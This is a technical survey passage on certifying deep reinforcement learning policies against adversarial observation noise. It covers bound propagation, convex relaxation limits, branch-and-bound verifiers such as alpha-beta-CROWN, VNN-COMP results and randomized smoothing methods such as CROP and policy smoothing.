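| Linear bound propagation | 3 | No | On the order of L²n³ multiplications |
| Triangles in a linear program | 3 | No | Up to about 2Ln linear programs |
| True maximum | 2 | Yes | Exponential in the worst case |

### CARRL and the action with the best worst case

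While the agent runs, CARRL uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value, then takes the action with the highest bound. Each bound is given by the formula above with the signs reversed, A·s + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|, where s is the observation the agent receives and εᵢ can differ between coordinates.

The bounds can be looser for choosing an action this way than for proving that the action never changes. In the example, the lower bounds are 2.5 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, so CARRL takes action 1 however loose the upper bounds are. The upper bounds matter only for a second guarantee. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that the Q-value the agent loses by not knowing the true state is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. In the example, this limit is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, although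 the agent actually loses nothing.

The same paper tests CARRL on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings, using a Q-network with two layers of 64 neurons. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The attacker shifts only the other agent's measured position, by up to 0.23 metres. Over 500 episodes per setting, collisions fell as CARRL's ε grew. Reward under attack rose until ε reached about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. With ε = 2, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds.

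In a version of CartPole that stops after 200 steps, the ordinary agent's reward fell from 200 to 105 when an attacker shifted every coordinate by 0.075. For the pole's angle, that shift is about a third of the tilt that ends the episode. CARRL with ε = 0.1 brought the reward back to 200. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* had earlier reported a drop from 199 to 141 under random noise of up to 0.25, and a recovery to 180. The CartPole network had only two layers and four units, so an exact verifier would have had very few cases to check.

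These rewards are measurements under a fairly weak attack, a single step along the network's gradient towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

Both tasks also have few uncertain inputs, two in the collision task and four in CartPole. The Pong experiment did not use network bounds. Its attacker could only move the ball down the screen by up to seven pixels, so CARRL moved the ball back up by each possible number of pixels, ran the network on the eight resulting images, and took the exact minimum. If all 28,224 numbers in the network's input could change independently, there would be far too many possible images to run. Linear bounds would still be computable, but each uncertain input widens the range of every first-layer neuron it feeds, so even a small ε would probably make most of those neurons unstable.

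Even a perfectly tight bound on the network's output would not bound reward, because of the estimation error that Kumar and colleagues point out. If that error never exceeded α, subtracting α from the output bound would give a valid bound on reward, as *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests. But proving that the error stays below a given α requires a guarantee about what training converges to, which the paper calls a major open problem. A large ε makes the error worse, because the box then contains states unlike any in the training data.

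A correct Q-function would not be enough either. Q(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, which requires it to observe later states correctly. An attacker who corrupts every observation breaks that assumption. Q(s, a) is also an average, so it does not bound the reward of a single episode.

### How perturbation size and depth add to the error

Larger perturbations make the triangles bigger. The area of a triangle is |l|u/2, so doubling the range of z quadruples it. A neuron may also be stable over a small box, and then it needs no triangle. If the box in the two-ReLU example is centred at x = 0.5, y = 0, the upper bounds for action 2 change with its radius as follows.

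| Radius | True maximum | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |

At radius 0.25, both ReLUs are always on and the triangle method gives the exact bound. Interval propagation already gives a bound that is too high, because it loses precision on weighted sums as well as on ReLUs.

A similar pattern appeared in the collision task. Only two inputs were uncertain, so the Q-values could be sampled densely and compared with CARRL's bounds. For small position errors, the bounds nearly matched the sampled values. For the largest region compared, the lowest sampled Q-value of one action was 0.3, while its certified lower bound was 0.16.

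Interval bounds get looser with depth even when no neurons are unstable. Suppose every layer replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), and the biases are large enough to keep all ReLUs on. Ignoring the constants from the biases, two layers turn (a, b) into (2a, 2b). The true range therefore doubles every two layers, but the interval bound doubles every layer, so it is 32 times too wide after 10 layers and 1,024 times too wide after 20. Linear bound propagation is exact on this network because it combines the weights of all layers before computing any range.

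The triangle method accumulates errors differently: loose bounds in early layers make later neurons appear unstable, and each of those neurons adds another triangle. Suppose the output q of the original example feeds into a neuron ReLU(q − 2.5) in the next layer. Since q is at most 2, this neuron is always off. But the triangle bound on q is 3, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and allow it an output of up to 0.5. A weight of 10 in the following layer would turn that into an error of 5.

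### The convex relaxation barrier

Solving the relaxed problem exactly can give tighter bounds than using one line above and one below each ReLU, but it made hardly any difference for CARRL. In the collision task, replacing Fast-Lin with the full linear program left more than 99% of actions unchanged when ε was below 0.1.

Salman and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. Their framework covers every method that relaxes each activation separately, given lower and upper limits on its input. These methods include interval propagation, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, the best possible method in this class is the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU, and they call its optimum the convex relaxation barrier.

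The barrier also applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound is the same even when the verifier takes the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs. The framework does not cover exact search, randomized smoothing, methods based on Lipschitz constants, or semidefinite relaxations, a kind of convex relaxation that takes more computation but can represent interactions between the neurons of a layer.

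To measure how far the barrier is from the true value, they computed it for image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). This took more than 22 years of processor time across 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a fast bound from the same class and with PGD, an attack that improves a perturbation over many small gradient steps. On MNIST they also ran an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

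The table shows their results for one normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The network misclassifies 2.05% of the unperturbed test images. The other columns give the share of images on which the attack succeeds and the share each method fails to certify.

| l∞ radius ε | Attack succeeds | Not certified by the full linear program | Not certified by the fast bound |
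|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.06% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 0.03 | 20.37% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| 0.05 | 53.37% | 97.95% | 99.39% |

A weak attack could explain only part of the gap. At ε = 0.02, the exact solver settled most of the images and showed that between 10.16% and 13.48% are not robust, so the best relaxation in the class fails to certify at least another 13% of images that are robust.

A second experiment measured certified radii on only ten images per dataset because the computation was so demanding. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the certified radius was between a fifth and two-thirds the size of the smallest perturbation that PGD found. On CIFAR-10 it was between half and two-thirds. The gap was smaller for MNIST networks trained with the bounds.

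The bounds were usually looser for deeper and wider networks. With adversarial training, the radius certified by the full linear program was smaller than the radius found by PGD by a median of 33% for two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 64% for nine such layers, and 79% for nine layers of 500. But doubling the number of convolutional layers in another adversarially trained network left the gap at 36%, so depth alone does not determine how loose the bounds are. These networks were all classifiers. Control policies tend to be shallower and have fewer inputs, which should make the bounds tighter, though a policy that plays Pong from images is more like the classifiers.

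### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangles in the original example are loose because each depends on a single number, z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still treat one ReLU at a time but relate its output to all the separate inputs of its weighted sum. In the example, ReLU(x + y) is at most 1 + y, because x is at most 1 and 1 + y is never negative. For the same reason, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. These two limits add to 2, which is enough to certify action 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the tightest relaxation of this kind for inputs in a box, and two polynomial-time algorithms that use it.

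Multi-neuron relaxations instead describe the joint behaviour of a group of ReLUs. Write z₁ for x + y and z₂ for x − y. As x and y range over their box, z₁ and z₂ fill only a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, because both cannot be large at once. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and here the hull of all possible inputs and outputs of the two ReLUs satisfies

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x + 1.

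The separate triangles gave the bound x + 2. The new bound is at most 2, so it certifies action 1. This improvement depends on restricting z₁ and z₂ to the diamond. If the verifier allowed any pair of values between −2 and 2, the joint hull would consist of the two old triangles and the bound would go back to 3.

This precision requires a lot of computation. A group of k neurons has k inputs and k outputs, so its hull lies in a space of 2k dimensions and may have to cover 2ᵏ on/off combinations. The number of possible groups also grows quickly, from 2,016 pairs to 41,664 triples in a layer of 64 unstable neurons. k-ReLU computes exact hulls for small groups and combines them. *PRIMA* (2021) reduces the computation with an approximate hull algorithm that works in fewer dimensions. Even so, solving the resulting constraints takes much longer than with separate triangles.

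Larger groups always give tighter bounds or equal ones, so experiments cannot show whether a large enough group would make the bounds exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it would not, even if the relaxation computes the exact hull of every layer. In their counterexample, a first layer of two ReLUs maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that fill a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute

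|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is never less than 1 on that set. But the convex hull must contain the point halfway between the tips of the spikes. That point is (1, 1), and there the formula gives 0. No relaxation that works layer by layer can exclude it, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 1,000. The result also holds for relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and for activations such as tanh.

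Mao and colleagues nevertheless show that any ReLU network has an equivalent version, with polynomially many extra neurons, for which some layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds. Relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle cannot achieve this even for a network that computes the larger of two numbers. Certification can still be slow, because unless P = NP, either constructing the equivalent network or computing the hulls of its layers takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

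A verifier can also compute exact bounds by dividing the perturbation set into smaller pieces and relaxing the network on each. Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations can need fewer pieces than triangle relaxations, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) builds an exact verifier that combines joint constraints with case splitting.

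## Exact verification by branching and what it costs

Most exact verifiers branch on unstable ReLUs, treating the on state (z ≥ 0) and the off state (z ≤ 0) as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation.

Splitting on a neuron is the branching half of branch and bound, and the bounding half uses the fast methods of the previous section. The verifier recomputes the bounds for each case, discards every case whose bound already proves the property, and splits the rest on another neuron. The search ends when no cases remain, which certifies the decision, or when the verifier finds a harmful input, which refutes it. A case in which every neuron is fixed is a linear program, so given enough time the search always ends with an answer.

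The two-ReLU example from the previous section needs very little branching. Action 1 is worth 2.5 and action 2 is worth ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1. The triangle bound of 3 for action 2 was too high to certify action 1.

| Case | Upper bound on action 2 as a formula | Its maximum | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | x + 2 | 3 | Splits on the first neuron |
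| First off | (x − y)/2 + 1 | 2 | Discards the case |
| First on | (x + y) + (x − y)/2 + 1 | 3 | Splits on the second neuron |
| First on, second off | x + y | 2 | Discards the case |
| Both on | 2x | 2 | Discards the case |

The three discarded cases cover the whole box, and 2 is less than 2.5, so action 1 is certified. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but the verifier could treat the two combinations with the first neuron off as one case.

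With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, and because verification is NP-hard, no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. The number of cases a verifier checks depends partly on the order of the splits. Splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the output produces two cases as difficult as the original, whereas a good split can also determine whether other neurons are on or off. Suppose again that the output q of the example feeds into ReLU(q − 2.5). Under the triangle bound of 3 on q, this third neuron looked unstable, so there could have been eight combinations. But q is at most 2 in each of the three final cases, so the third neuron is off in all of them and the verifier never splits on it.

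A verifier can also split the observation instead of the neurons. In the example, it could split the range of x into three pieces: −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The triangle bounds on these pieces are 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also certifies action 1. If action 1 were worth only 2.1, though, the last piece would have to be narrower than about 0.105, while the same neuron splits would still work. Splitting the observation suits policies with few inputs. It is infeasible for images, since halving the range of each of Pong's 100,800 inputs just once would create 2 to the power of 100,800 boxes.

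### One ReLU as a mixed-integer program

Branch and bound is much older than neural networks, and general-purpose optimization software already does it well. To use such software, a verifier writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u (with l negative and u positive) and output h, it adds a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

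- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·b
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)
- b is 0 or 1

If b = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which combined with h ≥ z gives h = z. If b = 0, the second line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. Stable neurons need no b, so the number of integer variables is k.

If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits together allow the largest h when b = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle. The triangle relaxation is thus the mixed-integer program without the whole-number requirement. In the example, the relaxed optimum at x = 1, y = 0 has b = 3/4 for both neurons. Because 3/4 is not a whole number, the solver branches on b = 0 and b = 1, the "off" and "on" cases of the table.

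The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but wide ranges make the search longer. Verifiers therefore usually run bound propagation first to narrow the ranges and find the stable neurons.

### What alpha,beta-CROWN adds

Solving a linear program for every case is slow when there are thousands of cases. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), the most successful verifier of recent years, replaces most of these programs with linear bound propagation, which it improves in three ways. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) summarizes these improvements.

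The first is to optimize the slopes α of the lines below the unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN adjusts the initial slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving. If both neurons in the example use the same α, the lower bound on action 2 is −2α, so gradient ascent would move α from Fast-Lin's 1/2 to the best value, 0.

The β stands for the split constraints. After a split the verifier knows the sign of z, but bound propagation maximizes over the whole box, including points where z has the wrong sign. Suppose the first neuron is off, so that x + y ≤ 0, and the output that remains to be bounded is 2x + y. Its maximum over the box is 3. But for any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x + y) can only raise the expression in this case, so

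2x + y ≤ 2x + y − β(x + y).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x, which is at most 1, the exact maximum for this case. α,β-CROWN has one such β for every fixed neuron and optimizes these βs together with the slopes.

After these changes, bounding a case consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. The verifier can therefore bound thousands of cases in one batch.

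Later versions also reuse earlier results from the search. If a settled case shows that no harmful input has neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, the verifier can add the constraint b₃ ≤ b₇ to all the other cases. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can tighten the ranges and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes the parts of a case that are already proven. Its developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it cut problem size and total running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

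### What the tools can settle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs all entrants on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each question, and the limits normally total no more than six hours. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first every year from 2021 to 2026.

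In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 92%, and third-placed PyRAT settled 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then bound propagation with optimized slopes, but never branches. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Branching accounts for part of this difference and hardware for another part, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

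The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. The table lists the 2026 benchmarks closest to control, with one image benchmark for comparison. It gives average time limits where the limits vary or where only the total is known.

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
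| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | About 90 s | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stable flight of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | Under 30 s | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 min | 100% |
| NN4Sys | Database lookups and video bitrates | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | About 110 s | 100% |
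| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |

The tools have improved considerably on ACAS Xu. The original verification times for these properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 within two minutes each. The CIFAR-100 share would be higher than 80% if it covered all images, because the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify.

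A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest networks in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Its verification queries cover large regions of the state space and include the quadrotor's dynamics, which a second small network approximates. The cersyve queries also cover a whole bounded state space, and they combine the policy, the dynamics and the safety certificate in one network.

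The competition also includes a benchmark of random 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks, similar to the networks in the hardness proofs. Four tools settled all 100 formulas, which have up to 100 variables. Random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary SAT solvers.

A certificate can be wrong if the verifier that produced it is faulty. The organizers penalized NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum for 58 and α,β-CROWN for one. Rounding can cause errors because verifiers usually model the network in exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision. Wrong "safe" answers are harder to catch than wrong "unsafe" ones, which are easily exposed by running the network on the supposed counterexample. The organizers name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term requirement.

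### More graphics processors

Machine learning practitioners usually deal with slow computation by adding hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two ways of splitting a large model across several GPUs for the α,β-CROWN software and tested them on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound computation between GPUs. For one very wide layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to limit communication between the GPUs, it used interval bounds for some hidden layers, which loosened the final bounds. In a six-layer network, they shifted by more than 700. Fully sharded data parallelism stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only while the verifier uses it. It produces the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% for networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

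Those savings apply to a single computation of the bounds. They almost disappeared during branch and bound, because most of the memory then holds the slopes α, which differ from case to case. For one handwritten-digit network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 megabytes on each GPU when two were used. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead.

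Neither approach reduces the number of cases. In the same experiment, both setups worked through 49,888 cases in ten rounds. Giving each GPU its own share of the cases, which the paper lists as future work, would save time. But in the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so even a perfect division among 1,024 GPUs would make it possible to handle only ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

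### Policies for video, radio and congestion control

The control benchmarks are not described as policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about such policies by studying three agents that manage computer networks. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for the next piece of a streamed video. CMARS divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, and Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data.

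Most earlier work on verifying such agents fixed one observation and checked whether a small change to it could alter the action. Zangooei and colleagues instead let the observation vary over its operating range. One property they check for Pensieve is that a slightly higher measured throughput must never lower the bitrate by three or more levels. They define similar properties for the other agents, along with robustness properties requiring that small errors in all the measurements never change the action too much.

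To check such a property, they join two copies of the policy, one that receives the observation x and one that receives x plus the small change s. They then ask a separate question for each forbidden pair of actions, such as "can the first copy choose 1440p while the second chooses 480p?" Pensieve needs 6 or 12 questions per property, and CMARS with 30 actions needs 105 or 210. This decomposition is exact, because the property fails when and only when at least one forbidden pair is possible. But each question involves twice as many ReLUs as the policy, and far more of them are unstable over a range of observations than around a single observation.

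Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN each had 600 seconds per question. Gurobi solves the mixed-integer encoding, and Marabou combines logical reasoning with case splitting. All three ran on a CPU, so α,β-CROWN could not use its main advantage, GPU acceleration. α,β-CROWN worked better here when it split the observation rather than the neurons.

The effect of network size appears mainly in the number of questions that timed out. Two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, earned nearly identical rewards throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer questions unsettled. CMARS policies have only two or three layers of 32 neurons. Gurobi settled every question for the two-layer policies but timed out on some for the three-layer ones, although the extra layer adds only about 1,000 parameters.

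No solver was best everywhere. For the larger Pensieve policy, about 60% of the settled questions were settled by only one of the two solvers that could run on it, compared with about 35% for the smaller policy. Running several solvers side by side is therefore an easy way to settle more questions.

The range of observations affected the results as much as the network did. For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties when each of the nine inputs could vary over 70% of its range. These proofs cover only about 4% of the full input space by volume, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. Over the full range, only Gurobi finished, and it found a violation of every property.

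Some of the violations would be serious in practice. In one lightly loaded state, changing the inputs of a CMARS policy by at most 0.001 raised its allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 available units. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that states like these were rare in training. However, the solvers searched all combinations of inputs in the range, some of which may never occur in a real network.

### Why training changes the verification time

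Two policies with the same architecture can take very different amounts of time to verify. Zangooei and colleagues checked one policy at several stages of training, keeping the number of parameters and the range of observations fixed, and found that the share of unsettled questions varied substantially. Early policies often violated the properties, which a solver can show with a single counterexample. Later ones behaved better, but some had more complicated decision boundaries and were harder to verify.

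The margin between the actions explains part of this. In the two-ReLU example, the verifier has to branch only when action 1 is worth between 2 and 3, where the decision is safe but the first bound of 3 is too loose to prove it. If action 1 were worth 3.5, that bound would certify the decision without splitting, and if it were worth 1.5, an attack would find the harmful input x = 1, y = 0 almost immediately. Training determines how many decisions fall in the range that requires branching.

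Training also determines how many neurons are unstable, because the weights and biases set the range of each z. For example, Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers whose training penalized loose bounds, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For networks trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, verification timed out on 6.6% of the images, and on 14.3% for a wider version. For the same two architectures at a radius of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3% of the images, even though the perturbation set was much larger.

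However, the narrower network's accuracy fell from about 84% to 57%. Misclassified images need no search, which lowers the timeout rate, but among correctly classified images the network's rate would still fall from about 7.9% to 2.3%. This is probably because training for the larger radius constrained the bounds more strongly and left fewer neurons unstable, an effect that designers can aim for deliberately.

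Even the function that a network computes does not fix its verification time. A neuron whose z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Relusplitter, another VNN-COMP benchmark, uses rewritings of this general kind to turn stable neurons into unstable ones without changing any output. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of its questions, which included the original networks as well as the rewritten ones, while PyRAT settled 78%.

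## Certificates from random noise and their sampling cost

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the observation, each with random noise added, and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the outputs. Because it uses only the outputs, unstable neurons don't matter, and the network can have any architecture as long as it is fast enough to run thousands of times.

This is compatible with the hardness results because smoothing certifies a different policy, one that includes the noise, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

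### How noise softens a sharp boundary

Suppose a function of a single number x outputs 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Near x = 0, a tiny change in x can flip the output. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x and average the outputs, the result is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below z. The slope of this curve is at most about 0.4/σ, so if σ is 0.1, changing x by 0.01 moves the average by at most 0.04.

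This function is the worst case. If a function's outputs lie between 0 and 1, its average under the noise has a slope of at most 0.4/σ in every direction, regardless of how many inputs the function has or how it computes its outputs.

### Smoothing a Q-network

CROP applies this idea to Q-values. For each action a, it replaces Q(s, a) with the average of the network's outputs over noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If all Q-values lie between Vmin and Vmax, Wu and colleagues prove that the average changes by at most

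L = √(2/π) · (Vmax − Vmin)/σ

per unit of l2 change in the observation. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Since √(2/π) is about 0.8, this L is valid but twice as large as it needs to be.

A sharper calculation gives the certified radius. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that Vmin becomes 0 and Vmax becomes 1. The action stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

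r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula works because σΦ⁻¹(q) never changes by more than the length of the perturbation. For the runner-up to catch up, the two quantities have to close the gap between them, and each can cover at most half of it if the perturbation is shorter than r.

If Q-values range from 0 to 10, the two averages are 7 and 5, and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.026. A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows the range of a Q-network's outputs in advance, and the radius depends on the range assumed. With the same averages and σ, a range of 0 to 100 would reduce the radius to 0.0085, and a range of 4 to 8 would raise it to 0.067.

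Wu and colleagues estimate the range from Q-values along sampled episodes and clip any output outside it. Even if the estimate is bad, the certificate is valid because the clipped network stays within the range. However, the certificate applies to the clipped network rather than the original. If the range is so narrow that clipping gives two actions the same value, there is no margin between them to certify.

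The averages also have to be estimated. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies of each observation and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of m bounded samples to

(Vmax − Vmin) · √(ln(1/α)/(2m))

with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, this is 1.2% of the range, so certification fails whenever the two best averages are less than 2.4% of the range apart. In the example, allowing for the error lowers the radius from 0.026 to 0.023. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The agent needs these averages to act as well, so an episode of 500 steps requires 5 million runs of the network.

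A larger σ multiplies the radius but also blurs the differences between actions. In Pong, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every training method. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, agents from three robust training methods kept their usual score up to σ = 4, four times the difference between black and white. Their certified radii didn't grow to match, and for one of the methods the radius fell slightly. The scores probably stayed high partly because an agent that mostly moves the chicken forward does fairly well even when it can't see the traffic.

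### An adversary that learns from the agent's actions

Kumar and colleagues certify the outcome of a whole episode instead of each action. Their method, policy smoothing, adds one sample of Gaussian noise to the observation at every step and runs the network once, so it requires almost no extra computation during play.

The standard proof for image classifiers compares the distribution of noisy inputs around the original image with the distribution around the perturbed one. Both are Gaussian, and one is a shifted copy of the other. The same proof would work for a whole episode, with all its observations treated as a single long input, if the adversary chose every perturbation in advance.

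In an episode, however, the adversary can learn something about the noise by watching the agent's actions. Suppose an episode has two observations, each a single number whose true value is 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary leaves the first observation alone. It then shifts the second by +1 if the agent's action shows that the first noisy value was positive, and by −1 otherwise. The second noisy value still averages 0, but its variance is 2 instead of 1 and it is correlated with the first. Shifting the original distribution by a fixed amount can't produce this, so the classifier proof doesn't apply. CROP's bounds on the mean and on a percentile of an episode's reward rely on a proof with this gap, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't be used against an adaptive attacker. Their worst-case bound, which comes from a search over the actions an attacker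 could cause, doesn't have this limitation.

Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with what they call an adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma. The original Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the event that loses the most probability when one distribution replaces another, among all events that start with probability p. The adaptive version reduces any adversary with an episode budget B to a very simple one:

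1. Randomness doesn't help the adversary. If it flips coins, some result of the coin flips is at least as damaging as the average over all of them.
2. In the worst case, an adversary that spends its whole budget does at least as much damage as one that saves some of it.
3. Consider the last two steps at which the adversary acts. Given everything that happened before them, the noise plus the two shifts is an ordinary shifted Gaussian. Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, so only the combined length of the two shifts matters, and a single shift of that length at the earlier step has the same effect in the worst case.
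4. Repeating the third step leaves one shift of length B, in one coordinate of the first observation.

What remains is a calculation with one normal variable. Call an episode a success if, for example, its total reward is at least 150. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then against any adversary with budget B it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

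For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(0.645), or 0.74. If B is twice σ, it is Φ(−0.355), or 0.36.

| Success without attack, p | Guarantee at B/σ = 1 | At B/σ = 2 | At B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Kumar and colleagues also show that the formula cannot be improved if only p, B and σ are known. They construct a one-step game in which the agent wins exactly when the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. An adversary who pushes that coordinate up by B lowers the winning probability to exactly the value the formula gives. A better guarantee would have to use knowledge of the environment or the policy.

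The formula can also give a lower bound on the mean reward if rewards are never negative. The mean is then the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold x, the probability of a reward above x. Applying the formula at every threshold replaces each probability with a lower bound, so the area under the new curve is a lower bound on the mean.

### Why long episodes need so many samples

Many threat models limit the perturbation at each step instead of over the whole episode. An adversary who can change each observation by up to ε in the l2 norm has a total l2 budget of √(Hε²) = ε√H over an episode of H steps.

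CROP's percentile bound uses this conversion. To find a reward that the attacked agent reaches in at least half of its episodes, Wu and colleagues look up a lower quantile of the rewards without an attack, namely the reward that the noisy agent falls below with probability

p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

Setting B = ε√H in the adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues gives the same expression, so the percentile bound also holds against an adaptive adversary.

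With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, p′ is 0.16 for 100 steps, so the bound on the median is the 16th percentile of the sampled rewards. For 10,000 steps, p′ is about 10⁻²³. To bound a quantile that low, the certifier has to play enough episodes for at least one reward to fall below it, which takes about 3/p′ episodes for 95% confidence.

| Steps H | ε√H/σ | p′ | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 18 |
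| 500 | 2.2 | 0.013 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 | 3,800 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |

The growth is exponential in H. For large z, Φ(−z) is close to exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Substituting z = ε√H/σ shows that, apart from a much slower factor of about √H, the number of episodes grows as

exp(ε²H/(2σ²)).

Unlimited computation wouldn't help much either. The bound for 10,000 steps would be so low that the noisy agent would earn less than it in only about one in 10²³ episodes. For most policies, such a bound is probably close to the lowest possible reward.

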